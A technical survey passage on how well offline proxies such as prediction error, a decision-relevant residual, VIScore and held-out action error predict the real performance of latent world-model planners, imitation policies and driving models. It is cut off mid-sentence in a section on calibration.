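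Suppose three plans have true costs of 1, 2 and 3, and three models predict those costs.

| Predicted costs | Mean squared error | Plan chosen | Extra cost of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 12, 13 | 100 | first (best) | 0 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 378 | first (best) | 0 |
| 1.6, 1.4, 3 | 0.24 | second | 1 |

The first model adds 10 to every cost and the second multiplies every cost by 10. Neither changes the order of the plans, so both lead to the best plan. The third model is far more accurate, but its small errors reverse the order of the two best plans, so it leads to the second-best one.

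Most recent experiments on this question use latent world models, which predict encoded images. The user supplies an image of the goal, and the planner scores each plan by the squared distance between its predicted final latent state and the goal's latent state. The planner usually searches with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which draws a few hundred random plans, keeps those with the smallest distances, draws new plans near them, and repeats.

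In this setting, an error shared by all predictions is usually harmless, but it can change which plan is chosen. For example, if the goal is at 0 on a line and cost is squared distance from the goal, two plans that really end at 1 and 2 have costs of 1 and 4. If a model places both outcomes 10 units too far to the right, the predicted costs are 121 and 144, and the better plan still has the lower cost. If it places both 2 units too far to the left, the predicted positions are −1 and 0, with costs of 1 and 0, and the worse plan is chosen. A shared error in the latent state has the same effect as moving the goal the same distance in the opposite direction.

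Min and colleagues measured how much of the prediction error is shared across candidate plans. They ran 300 candidate plans from the same simulator state and split the latent error into a shared part, which is the average over the candidates, and a part specific to each plan. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. They then used the true outcomes to correct one part at a time. In six of those 14 cases, correcting only the plan-specific part gave better rankings and better plans than correcting only the shared part, even though it left more total error. In a separate study of LeWorldModel, however, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks. The split also depends on the candidates. With four more varied plans per state, the plan-specific part was larger in 15 of 16 cases.

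### The decision-relevant residual

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, define a quantity that leaves out the harmless errors. Let $c_k$ be the true cost of candidate $k$ in some state and $\hat c_k$ the predicted cost. Multiplying every predicted cost by a positive number $a$ and adding a constant $b$ cannot change the choice. The decision-relevant residual (DRR) is the largest error that remains after the best adjustment of this kind:

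$$\text{DRR}=\inf_{a>0,\,b}\;\max_k\left|a\hat c_k+b-c_k\right|.$$

The DRR is zero for the first two models in the table. For the third, the best adjustment is $a=0.625$ and $b=0.5625$, which turns the predictions into 1.5625, 1.4375 and 2.4375. Each differs from its true cost by 0.5625, so the DRR is 0.5625.

If $j$ is the plan with the lowest predicted cost and $k^*$ the plan with the lowest true cost, the loss from choosing $j$ satisfies

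$$c_j-c_{k^*}\le 2\,\text{DRR}.$$

To prove this, fix any $a>0$ and $b$, and let $u_k=a\hat c_k+b-c_k$ be the error left after the adjustment. Plan $j$ has the lowest predicted cost and therefore the lowest adjusted cost, so $c_j+u_j\le c_{k^*}+u_{k^*}$. Rearranging gives $c_j-c_{k^*}\le u_{k^*}-u_j$, which is at most twice the largest $|u_k|$. This holds for every $a$ and $b$, including those that minimize the largest error. In the example, the bound is 1.125 and the actual loss is 1. The bound also implies that the planner chooses correctly whenever the second-best plan's true cost exceeds the best plan's by more than twice the DRR.

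For their measurements, Lu and colleagues replace the maximum with a root mean square and divide by the spread of the true costs. The resulting residual is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true costs across the candidates in one state. When $\rho$ is not positive, the residual is 1. A correlation of 0.6 gives a residual of 0.8, and 0.95 gives 0.31.

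The DRR requires the true cost of every candidate action sequence, but a log records the outcome of only one sequence per state, so logged data alone is not enough to compute it. Lu and colleagues obtained the missing outcomes by executing each candidate in a simulator. A second learned model could replace the simulator, but if both models were trained on the same log, they might share the errors that the DRR is meant to detect.

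### Optimism among near-ties

A planner is most likely to choose wrongly when several candidates have almost the same cost, and CEM creates this situation by concentrating its search on similar plans. The planner then also tends to underestimate the cost of the plan it picks. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, explained that even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the option that looks best tends to be too favourable. The same effect inflates the best proxy score when a developer compares many configurations. For $L$ plans with equal true cost and independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the bias grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log L}$ when $L$ is large. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their simulation results, confirmed that the bias shrinks as the true values move apart.

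This optimism is harmless among exactly tied plans, but it does harm when many plans are slightly worse than the best one. Suppose one plan has a true cost of 1, its competitors have a true cost of 2, and every prediction has an independent error with standard deviation 1. Against one competitor, the planner picks the good plan 76% of the time. Against 99, it does so about 8% of the time, because the errors usually give at least one competitor a lower predicted cost than the good plan. Lu and colleagues saw a similar effect in their data. As they added candidates, selection by true outcomes kept improving, while selection by predicted outcomes levelled off.

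Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, tracked how well predicted cost ranked plans over the course of a CEM search on PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose. The table gives the rank correlation between each plan's predicted cost and its measured cost when run in the simulator. DA-LeWM is their version of LeWorldModel, with extra training to predict actions.

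| Model | First, random plans | Halfway through the search | Final 30 plans | Success after one epoch of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 49.3% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.54 | 0.25 | −0.01 | 92.7% |

Neither model could rank the final plans, yet the models' success rates were far apart. A likely reason is that better ranking early in the search leads it to a better region, where the last choice matters little. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) supports this explanation. After a small search, the top-scored plan was far better than a random final candidate, but after the wide search that developers normally use, the two succeeded at similar rates. A ranking score should therefore cover the whole search. Like the DRR, these correlations require simulator runs.

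### Testing the residual on 18 configurations

Lu and colleagues tested whether a fall in the DRR predicts better choices. They used two model families: LeWorldModel, which learns its own image encoder, and DINO-WM, which predicts the features of a pretrained one. The five tasks were PushT, Two-Room navigation, Wall (another navigation task), Reacher (a two-joint arm) and Cube (a robot arm that moves a block). They took six released combinations of model and task, applied three recipes for further training to each, and trained each of the 18 resulting configurations with three random seeds.

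In each test state, they froze the planner's final population, drew 128 candidates from it and executed them all. Every model scored the same candidates, so any difference in which one was chosen came from the model, not the search. To measure improvement, they took the gap in task error between the candidate chosen using the original model and the one that would have been chosen using the true outcomes, and calculated the share of that gap that training closed.

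On the development states, further training lowered prediction error in all 18 configurations, by up to 23%, but significantly improved action selection in only 7.

| | PushT with DINO-WM | Cube with LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in squared prediction error | 23% | 23% |
| Fall in DRR | 19% | 3% |
| Share of the selection gap closed on test states | 57% | 8% |

On Cube, training changed 80% of the picks on the development states. It improved 13% of picks and made 16% worse, and the rest were ties.

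Across the 18 configurations, the fall in DRR on development states had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the selection gain on separate test states. The fall in squared error had a correlation of 0.61, so squared error was still informative when the same model was trained further. The difference between the two correlations is uncertain because the 18 points come from only six combinations of model and task. The team had also preregistered pairwise accuracy, the share of candidate pairs that a model puts in the right order, as its predictor instead of DRR. Pairwise accuracy had a correlation of 0.73.

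The team fixed nine hypotheses before labelling any test states. Two of them concern a selection rule meant to reduce optimism. Three checkpoints trained with different seeds score every candidate. The rule puts their costs on a common scale, averages them so that errors specific to one checkpoint partly cancel, and adds a penalty where the checkpoints disagree.

| Hypothesis | Result on test states |
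|---|---|
| Further training improves selection on PushT with LeWorldModel | Closed 26% of the gap |
| The same on PushT with DINO-WM | Closed 57% of the gap |
| Further training improves selection in Two-Room | Closed 7%; the interval includes no effect |
| The same on Wall | Closed 17%; the interval includes no effect |
| Pairwise accuracy predicts the gain better than squared error does | 0.73 against 0.61 |
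| The rate of severe misses does not change | It fell in 3 of 18 configurations |
| Adding executed candidates to the training data makes no difference | No difference in any of 6 comparisons |
| Averaging beats a single checkpoint in at least half of the configurations | 12 of 18, with a median gain of 1.6 points of the gap |
| Averaging raises closed-loop success with LeWorldModel | Higher in 6 of 9 comparisons, by 0.5 percentage points on average |

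The closed-loop gains were modest. On PushT with LeWorldModel, success was 88.0% before further training, 89.6% with one further-trained checkpoint and 92.0% when three were averaged. One checkpoint with three times as many samples, which uses as much compute as averaging, reached 89.3%. Success was already near its ceiling on most tasks, which limited the possible gains.

Averaging removes only the errors that checkpoints do not share, and seeds of one recipe shared most of theirs, scoring between 0 and 0.28 on a scale where 1 means fully independent errors. Disagreement between checkpoints is also limited as an offline substitute for the DRR, because it does not reveal shared errors. The averaging rule needs no trials when it runs, so someone with only a log can use it. Averaging without the penalty beat a single checkpoint in 16 of 18 configurations.

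Closed-loop success is an imperfect measure of a model because it also depends on the planner. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) kept three published models fixed and changed only how CEM samples plans. These models take actions in blocks of five, but the standard planner samples each of the five independently, so their average hardly varies between plans. Sampling one decision per block cut failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so at least 55% of the original failures came from the search, which measures of model error don't capture. On Wall, the new planner removed 11 of DINO-WM's 13 failures, while replacing its predictor with a newer one removed 2.

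### Errors on the states the planner reaches

In July 2026 You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, proved a related bound. Let $D(u)$ be the true cost of plan $u$ and $\hat D(u)$ the predicted cost. If $\hat u$ is the plan with the lowest predicted cost and $u^*$ the best plan, then

$$D(\hat u)-D(u^*)\le 2\,\sup_{u}\left|\hat D(u)-D(u)\right|.$$

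The bound of You et al. uses the largest prediction error over all the plans considered, although they describe the target as accurate cost prediction at the chosen plan. The preceding step in their proof gives a more informative bound. The loss is at most the amount by which the model overestimates the best plan's cost plus the amount by which it underestimates the chosen plan's cost, so errors on other plans do not enter this bound. The DRR bound is never looser than the bound of You et al., because leaving the costs unadjusted ($a=1$, $b=0$) is one of the adjustments it allows. For the predictions 11, 12 and 13, the bound of You et al. is 20 and the DRR bound is 0.

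The more important part of You et al.'s argument is where the errors occur. Like a new policy, the plans under comparison often lead to states that the log does not contain, and held-out error does not measure the model's accuracy there. They use the term "holes" for the dangerous states, where the model predicts a low cost but the true cost is high. They suggest adding counterfactual data in these states or penalising plans that leave the data, which is the idea behind MOPO's penalty.

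They tested the argument on Two-Room and PushT, with two training objectives and three seeds each. Planning success had a rank correlation of 0.024 with single-step validation error and 0.62 with a score of prediction accuracy on the states the planner reached. Three PushT models had validation losses between 0.0089 and 0.0103 and success rates of 78%, 84% and 92%. Within one training run, the model from the epoch with the lowest validation loss succeeded 90% of the time, and the model from the epoch before it succeeded 98% of the time. With 12 runs on two tasks, these are rough estimates, and You and colleagues ask for a replication with more seeds. They also report that choosing models by their accuracy on planner-reached states did not beat choosing them by measured success.

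The planner-reachable score compares predictions with actual outcomes in the states the planner can reach, so computing it requires trials or a simulator. You et al. also computed a substitute from only the model and held-out data, which measures how strongly a prediction changes when its input moves away from the data. It was between 9.8 and 11.4 for every combination of task and objective, and they use it to explain the mechanism, not to rank individual models.

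Prediction errors can also change how a model ranks whole policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some policy above another that earns more return in the real environment. The paper proves that on large sets of policies every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly by their real return or gives them all the same value. A learned model will almost always reverse some pair, so configurations should be compared by how much return these reversals lose.

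### When the cost ranks plans wrongly

The DRR treats the latent cost of a plan's true outcome as the correct answer, but that cost can rank plans badly. On Cube, Min and colleagues found almost no correlation between the latent cost and the block's physical distance from the goal, even when they computed the cost from true outcomes, so better prediction cannot fix this problem.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, traced a planning failure in Two-Room to the latent distance used in the planner's cost. A linear map recovers the agent's position from LeWorldModel's latent state with an explained variance of 0.998, but the directions that encode position account for only 0.5–0.7% of the squared latent distance, so the rest of the latent state dominates the cost. Planning succeeded in 1.7% of cases with the full distance and in 90.8% with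 the position directions alone. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* reports a similar fault in the same task. Latent distance to the goal stopped rising at about 80 units of true distance and fell beyond about 120, so moving away from a distant goal could lower the planner's cost.

Li and colleagues kept the world model fixed and learned a new cost from the log by training a small network to predict how many steps separated two states in the same trajectory. On a Two-Room test with distant goals, this raised success from 7.0% to 96.7%. On a shared set of candidates, it raised the rank correlation between cost and true path length from 0.018 to 0.729. The gains depended on coverage, with success at 100% when the training trajectories often passed through the doorway and 0% when they rarely did. On PushT with distant goals, a variant trained on the task state improved the ranking of candidates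 much more than it improved success, which rose from 40.0% to 52.7% at one distance and from 16.0% to 22.0% at a longer one.

Logged data are enough to train this cost and measure its error on held-out pairs, but not to compute the rank correlation, which compares the cost with known task geometry or simulated outcomes. The held-out error measures how well the cost predicts time under the behaviour policy, and a log full of detours would make nearby states look far apart.

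The point in a plan at which the planner evaluates the cost can also matter. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang note that a planner often scores the final state of a long plan but executes only the first part before planning again. Scoring the state at the end of the executed part instead repaired performance on PushT and Two-Room without changing the model.

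### VIScore, a diagnostic that needs no trials

Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026), in *VIScore*, propose a score between 0 and 1 that they compute from the model and logged trajectories. It multiplies three factors:

$$\text{VIScore}=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{d_{\text{tol}}}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma_{\text{roll}}}\right)\cdot\min\!\left(\frac{m}{82},\,1\right)\cdot(1-\hat p).$$

The first factor, veracity, compares the model's error with the precision the task requires. $\sigma_{\text{roll}}$ is the error after a multi-step rollout under logged actions, and $d_{\text{tol}}$ is the latent distance corresponding to the task's success tolerance. Wu and colleagues estimate this distance from pairs of logged frames whose physical separation is close to the tolerance. Veracity is 0.68 when the rollout error is half the tolerance and 0.38 when the two are equal.

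The second factor, influence, is whether different actions lead to predictions that differ by more than the model's error. Wu and colleagues perturb logged actions inside the model and compute $m$, an information measure of how many distinguishable outcomes the actions can produce. Increasing $m$ above 82 does not raise the score.

The third factor, sobriety, tests for optimism. Wu and colleagues take 64 points on logged expert trajectories and set the goal to the state the expert reached. They then run a small search in the model for actions with a lower predicted cost than the expert's, and $\hat p$ is the fraction of points where the search finds any. The expert's actions reached the goal, so in a deterministic environment no other actions can do better, and each one the search finds is an ordering error or a tie. The test makes limited use of the one outcome per state that a log contains.

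The rank correlation between VIScore and planning success was 0.91 on 103 checkpoints from training runs not used to set the score's constants, 0.75 on checkpoints from four other world-model methods, and 0.87 on a new maze task. The first two figures pool several tasks, so they partly reflect differences in difficulty between tasks. Someone tuning a system for one task needs the correlation within that task. On the 103 checkpoints, this was 0.84 for PushT, 0.72 for Reacher and 0.83 for Two-Room, and $m$ alone did about as well, with 0.73, 0.82 and 0.86. The checkpoints also came from every epoch of training, and telling a half-trained model from a finished one is easier than ranking finished ones.

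Scoring a checkpoint with VIScore takes about seven seconds and no trials, but Wu and colleagues chose the threshold of 82 using checkpoints whose success they had already measured in simulation. Thresholds between 55 and 129 gave similar results, and the score carried over to the maze without refitting. The log must also record physical states, because without them the tolerance can't be converted into latent space.

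The score failed on Cube, where its correlation with success was −0.29 on the development checkpoints. Success there depends on whether the gripper closes on the block, a discrete event that none of the three factors measures. Wu and colleagues left Cube out of the pooled figures. The correlation also depends on the planner. On a fixed set of 36 checkpoints, the pooled correlation was 0.81 with CEM, 0.51 with a planner that samples plans only once, and 0.12 with one that improves a single plan by gradient descent. With both of the weaker planners, success fell far more on some tasks than on others, and a score computed mostly from the model cannot predict those differences.

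## Action-prediction error for policies learned by imitation

Imitation learning, of which behavioural cloning is the most common form, trains a policy to copy demonstrations, so it needs no dynamics model, planner or reward. The natural proxy is the error in predicting the demonstrator's action on demonstrations kept out of training. For $n$ held-out steps, the squared version is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|\pi(s_i)-a_i\right\|^2,$$

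where $\pi(s_i)$ is the policy's action and $a_i$ the demonstrator's. Some developers use absolute differences instead. For discrete actions the usual score is cross-entropy, the average of $-\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$, which is low when the policy gives a high probability to the action the demonstrator took. Driving researchers call this open-loop evaluation, because the policy's own actions never affect its next input.

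### How small errors grow

Suppose a policy makes a mistake on 1% of steps when it starts from states the demonstrator visited, and a task takes 100 steps. A mistake can lead to a state that no demonstration contains, where the 1% figure no longer applies. In the worst case, every later step is also wrong. The policy then completes the task without a mistake only 37% of the time, and the expected number of wrong steps is about 37, compared with one if mistakes didn't affect later steps. For an error rate $\epsilon$ and $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is at most $\epsilon T(T+1)/2$, so it can grow with the square of the task's length. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, a study of imitation on a physical robot arm, traces the argument to work by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell in 2011.

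The pattern of the errors matters as well as their size. If a car's heading is off by 1 degree, alternately left and right, the car wobbles but stays in its lane. If the heading is always 1 degree too far left, the car is 1.7 metres off course after 100 metres. The average absolute error is the same in both cases.

### Several correct actions

Often more than one action is right. Suppose half of the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left (action −1) and half on the right (action +1).

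| Policy | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always straight ahead (0) | 1 | 1 | hits the obstacle |
| Always left | 2 | 1 | passes |
| Left or right at random | 2 | 1 | passes |

Squared error favours the only policy that crashes, because the average of the demonstrated actions minimises it. Absolute error does not distinguish the three.

Like the mixture models on Acrobot, a policy that outputs a probability distribution can put weight on both sides. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a study known as robomimic, measured how much this matters for control. Its default policy outputs a mixture of Gaussians. Replacing it with one that predicts a single action significantly reduced success when training on data from several operators, by 58% in relative terms on a task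 where two arms pass a hammer between them.

### Demonstrations that should not be copied

Action error also treats every recorded action as correct, even when the log contains failures. In one robomimic dataset, an operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one placing a can in a bin and the other tossing it outside. A policy that reproduced this log perfectly would have the lowest possible cross-entropy and would fail about half the time. Behavioural cloning on this dataset succeeded in 64% of trials.

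In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent, an AI system that writes and revises programs, a simulator's source code and a log, and asked it to write a control program without running any trials. The agent could check a draft by comparing the draft's actions with recorded ones, looking for agreement with high-return episodes and disagreement with low-return ones. Zhang and colleagues caution that such comparisons do not directly establish a program's return. The table gives results on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert.

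| Log | Behavioural cloning | Agent's program | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-quality policy | 78.8 | 70.5 | 83.7 |
| Mixture from a policy still in training | 57.5 | 17.4 | 81.8 |
| Medium-quality and expert policies | 108.7 | 107.1 | 110.1 |

TD3+BC, which adds a learned estimate of each action's value to imitation, lost little on the mixed log, where the program did worst. Factors other than copying could also explain the program's low score. Zhang and colleagues found the agent weaker in general on tasks that need precise continuous control, and the program's score on the mixed log varied widely between attempts, with a standard deviation of 17.6.

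### Open-loop error and driving

For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 models to steer a simulated car from camera images, varying the training data, network and training procedure. At 11 points during each model's training, they measured its steering error on held-out driving and the share of 25 trips that the car completed. For each offline measure of steering error, the table gives the strength of its correlation with the share of trips completed, in a town and weather absent from training, among the half of the models that did best on that measure.

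| Held-out data | Error measure | Correlation with trips completed |
|---|---|---|
| Front camera, expert driving | Squared error | 0.39 |
| Front camera, expert driving | Absolute error | 0.61 |
| Front camera, expert driving | Share of steps with a large error relative to the expert's steering angle | 0.64 |
| Front camera, expert driving | Wrong choice of left, straight or right | 0.65 |
| Front camera, with noise added to the steering | Squared error | 0.54 |
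| Three cameras | Squared error | 0.77 |

Changing the held-out data improved the correlation with driving performance more than changing the error formula did. Two of the three cameras pointed 30 degrees to either side, so they recorded roughly what a car would see after drifting off course. Noise in the steering forced the expert to recover, so the log also included recoveries. Both changes bring the held-out set closer to the states that an imperfect policy reaches. Codevilla and colleagues also tried summing errors over several steps to catch a steady bias like the one-degree drift, but this did not improve the correlation.

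They then tested how well a developer could choose settings by prediction error. For each of six settings in each of two towns, they checked whether the value with the lowest error also gave the best driving. Squared error picked the best value in 6 of 12 cases and the relative-error measure in 10. A random pick would have been right in about 5, so squared error was hardly better than guessing. Two models had similar prediction errors, yet one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The model that crashed made a large but brief error in a turn, which had little effect on its average error.

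More recent driving systems output a planned path instead of a steering angle, and developers measure its distance from the human driver's path. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for seven systems that also had a score from closed-loop simulation. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance and driving score, but the seven pairs in their table give −0.14. With seven systems, neither value is distinguishable from zero. UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-worst driving score.

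A different open-loop score did much better. The benchmark NAVSIM plays back recorded traffic around a planned four-second path and checks the path for collisions, leaving the road, near misses, discomfort and lack of progress. Across eight systems, the combined score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving on another benchmark, Bench2Drive. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83. Collisions alone had only 0.45, because nearly all the systems avoided them in more than 98% of cases. The most cautious system, SafeDrive, fell from third on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive, which penalises slow driving. The evidence is thin, because there were only eight systems and the two benchmarks test them under different conditions. The score also no longer measures imitation, and it needs a map, the positions of other vehicles and hand-written rules for good driving. Few fields have equivalents.

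Wang and colleagues also describe a study by Waymo, the driverless-car company, in which open-loop loss and closed-loop failures followed a regular relationship as engineers added data and compute to one family of models, but the relationship did not hold between families.

### Choosing a checkpoint for a robot arm

The robomimic study compared six algorithms. Three learned by imitation: behavioural cloning, a version with a recurrent network that uses earlier observations, and a hierarchical version that sets subgoals. Two were offline reinforcement learning algorithms, BCQ and conservative Q-learning, and the sixth, IRIS, combined subgoals with a learned value function. The five simulated tasks ranged from lifting a cube to assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it, and three also had a version on a real arm. The human data were 200 demonstrations per task from one skilled operator, or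 300 from six operators of mixed ability.

Mandlekar and colleagues tested policies in simulation throughout training, with 50 trials each time. They compared the best checkpoint in each run with the one that had the lowest validation loss and with the last one, neither of which requires trials to identify. Both had success rates 10% to 100% below the best, in relative terms.

Part of that gap arises because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to overstate true performance. Each run had 40 measurements, or 30 for policies that used images. If all 40 checkpoints truly succeeded half the time, any fixed choice would look roughly 23% worse than the one that scored highest. Such noise could explain the smallest losses but not those near 100%.

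The researchers could not test every checkpoint on the real arm, so they ran the last one with settings carried over from simulation. In 30 trials per task, it lifted a cube 96.7% of the time, moved a can 73.3% of the time and hung a tool 3.3% of the time.

### The arm that never moved

Cowling's 2026 study made the comparison on a physical arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. It covered four kinds of policy, each trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. ACT predicts a sequence of future actions directly, while Diffusion Policy refines random noise into actions. SmolVLA and π0.5 start from large pretrained models that link images, language and actions. Cowling scored 82 trained policies on 25 held-out demonstrations and ran them 930 times on the arm. Some Diffusion Policy models were trained on demonstrations that left out the idle time before the operator first moved.

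| Policy | Rank correlation of action error with success | Value expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Correlation among policies with equal amounts of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

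Policies with lower error succeeded more often (first column), but the correlation is almost the same as it would be if error reflected only how much data a policy had learned from (second column). Among policies with equal amounts of data, the correlation is close to zero. The study could have missed a modest relationship, because most policies had only ten trials, which leaves an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points in each one's success rate.

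Ranking different kinds of policy by error was misleading. At 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90, so policies with lower error tended to succeed less often. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials. Some of this reversal is an artefact, because Cowling averaged errors over the steps each policy executes before replanning, and errors grow with distance into the future. Diffusion Policy executes 24 steps and ACT executes 100. SmolVLA and π0.5 are comparable because both execute 50, and their errors were similar, at 4.98 and 5.11, but their success rates were 38% and 73%.

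The difference was almost entirely in whether the arm moved at all. It never left its rest position in 47% of SmolVLA's trials and 96% of untrimmed Diffusion Policy's, but it always started with π0.5. When it did start, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time and π0.5 73%. Held-out demonstrations cannot contain this failure, because the operator always moved eventually. They do begin with an idle stretch where the recorded action is to stay still, so a policy that never moves scores well there. Removing the idle stretch from the training data raised Diffusion Policy's success from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70, although the trimmed policies scored slightly worse on their own held-out data. Dim lighting on the test bench also contributed. The same untrimmed Diffusion Policy policies started in 2 of 50 trials in dim light and 16 of 50 in brighter light.

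Validation loss and action error can move in opposite directions. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn to remove noise added to demonstrations during training, and their loss measures how well they do so. During training, this loss rose two- to fivefold on held-out demonstrations while the error of the fully denoised actions fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended every run a tenth of the way through, when action error was up to 41% higher than at the end.

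Cowling recommends using held-out action error to decide when to stop training and to spot broken runs, but not to choose between random seeds, finished checkpoints or kinds of policy. The advice on stopping has less support, because Cowling tested only final checkpoints on the arm.

### Sampling an action or taking the most probable one

Run-time settings are even harder to choose from held-out loss, because many of them apply only after the network has produced its output. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) give a clear example in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*. They mainly study a planner that collapsed in some training runs while its validation loss kept improving, but for comparison they also trained a cloned policy on a simulated lunar landing task. At each step, the policy either does nothing or fires the left, right or main engine. They trained it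 on 285 successful landings by human pilots, kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation cross-entropy, and ran the same weights in two ways from the same 20 starting conditions.

| Choice of action | Mean return | Worst return | Landings above +200 | Returns below −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled from the policy's probabilities | +185.6 | −190.8 | 15 | 1 |
| Most probable action | −190.2 | −681.5 | 2 | 12 |

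The pilots controlled their descent by pulsing the main engine, which they fired on 42.3% of steps. The policy learned the probability of firing, so where the pilots fired 55% of the time, a perfect copy assigns firing a probability of 0.55. Sampling from it reproduces the pulses and their average thrust. Taking the most probable action fires the engine on every such step, which pushes the lander into states the pilots never visited. Where firing is slightly less probable than doing nothing, the same rule never fires the engine.

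Cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same whether the policy takes the most probable action or samples one. Counting how often the chosen action matches the pilot's would favour taking the most probable action, which is the setting that crashes. In states where the only options are firing, with probability 0.55, and doing nothing, the most probable action matches the pilot 55% of the time and a sampled action only 50.5%.

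A developer could have caught this fault from the log by counting how often each setting would fire the main engine in the recorded states and comparing the result with the pilots' 42.3%. That check would reveal a wrong average thrust, but not which setting has the higher return. Sampling is not always better. The same paper ran its reinforcement-learning policies without sampling actions, and the best of those trained inside its learned model averaged +189.5 over 100 episodes. The right choice depends on whether the policy's probabilities represent how often to take each action or uncertainty about which action is best.

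### Tuning run-time settings on closed-loop episodes

The winner of the 2026 RoboEval challenge, a contest in two-armed robot manipulation, chose run-time settings by running the policy. Larchenko (2026), in *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning*, started from π0.5 and tuned about 20 settings separately for each of eight tasks. The settings included the randomness of the sampled actions, the number of refinement steps, the number of actions executed before replanning, the playback speed, and which cameras to ignore. All episodes ran in a physics simulator.

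Larchenko's tuner models an episode's score as a sum of smooth curves, one for each setting, with adjustments for each task. Before each episode, it draws one plausible set of curves given the scores so far and uses the settings that score highest on those curves. This method, called Thompson sampling, tries uncertain settings often and drops poor ones quickly. The episodes also served as training data for the policy, 2,000 per cycle.

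The chosen values differed widely between tasks. The policy used 5 refinement steps for handling books and 19 for lifting a pot. It executed 7 actions before replanning when handing over a cube and 25 when closing a box. The best values also changed as the policy improved. Early in training, the tuned playback speed was 1.5 to 3.9 times the speed the policy had planned, because the policy moved more slowly than its demonstrators. After further training, the tuned speed settled near the planned speed. A value tuned for one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for the next, even on the same task.

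The final system scored 0.988 out of 1 on 1,000 new starting conditions per task. Tuning was only one reason, since Larchenko also used reinforcement learning, generated demonstrations and practice at recovering from failures, and did not measure how much each contributed. The method also depends on quick trials. At one minute per episode, including the reset, one cycle of 2,000 episodes would occupy a physical robot for 33 hours.

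## Calibration of uncertainty as a selection criterion

In the lunar-landing example, the policy's probability of firing reflected how often the pilots fired, not doubt about whether firing was right. A dynamics model's uncertainty can also come from two sources, and a solver that doesn't distinguish them will avoid actions it shouldn't. Squared prediction error doesn't take stated uncertainty into account, so calibration is a separate proxy for deployed performance. It matters most when the solver uses the uncertainty to determine how much to rely on the model.

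### Noise in the environment and ignorance in the model

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment. Two patients with the same recorded state and infusion rate can have different glucose readings an hour later, and collecting more records will not remove that variation. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having limited data on a state and action, and it shrinks as the log gains more.

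An ensemble of Gaussian models gives an estimate of each. If member $i$ of $N$ predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, the combined forecast has variance

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i\sigma_i^2}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{ignorance}}.$$

Suppose five members forecast glucose, in mg/dL, under two infusion rates, and each has a standard deviation of 10.

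| Infusion rate | Predicted means | Noise term | Ignorance term | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 138, 139, 140, 141, 142 | 100 | 2 | 10.1 |
| Never tried | 70, 95, 110, 125, 150 | 100 | 730 | 28.8 |

The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is only as reliable as the models that estimate it. The usual benchmark simulators are deterministic, so all of the error there is epistemic, and each ensemble member's $\sigma_i$ is an estimate of its own mistakes, as Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024) point out in *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning*. In medical data, if nobody recorded a patient's meals, the model treats their effect on glucose as noise, although a better record would make it predictable. Training can also distort the estimates, because the variances of Gaussian ensembles can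 collapse or explode (*IPD*, 2026).

### Three ways to measure calibration

Interval coverage is the share of held-out outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals.

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance checks all interval widths at once. For each held-out transition, the tester computes the outcome's predictive quantile $u_i$, the probability that the model gave to a value at or below the one observed. If the model is calibrated, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The KS distance is the largest departure from an even spread,

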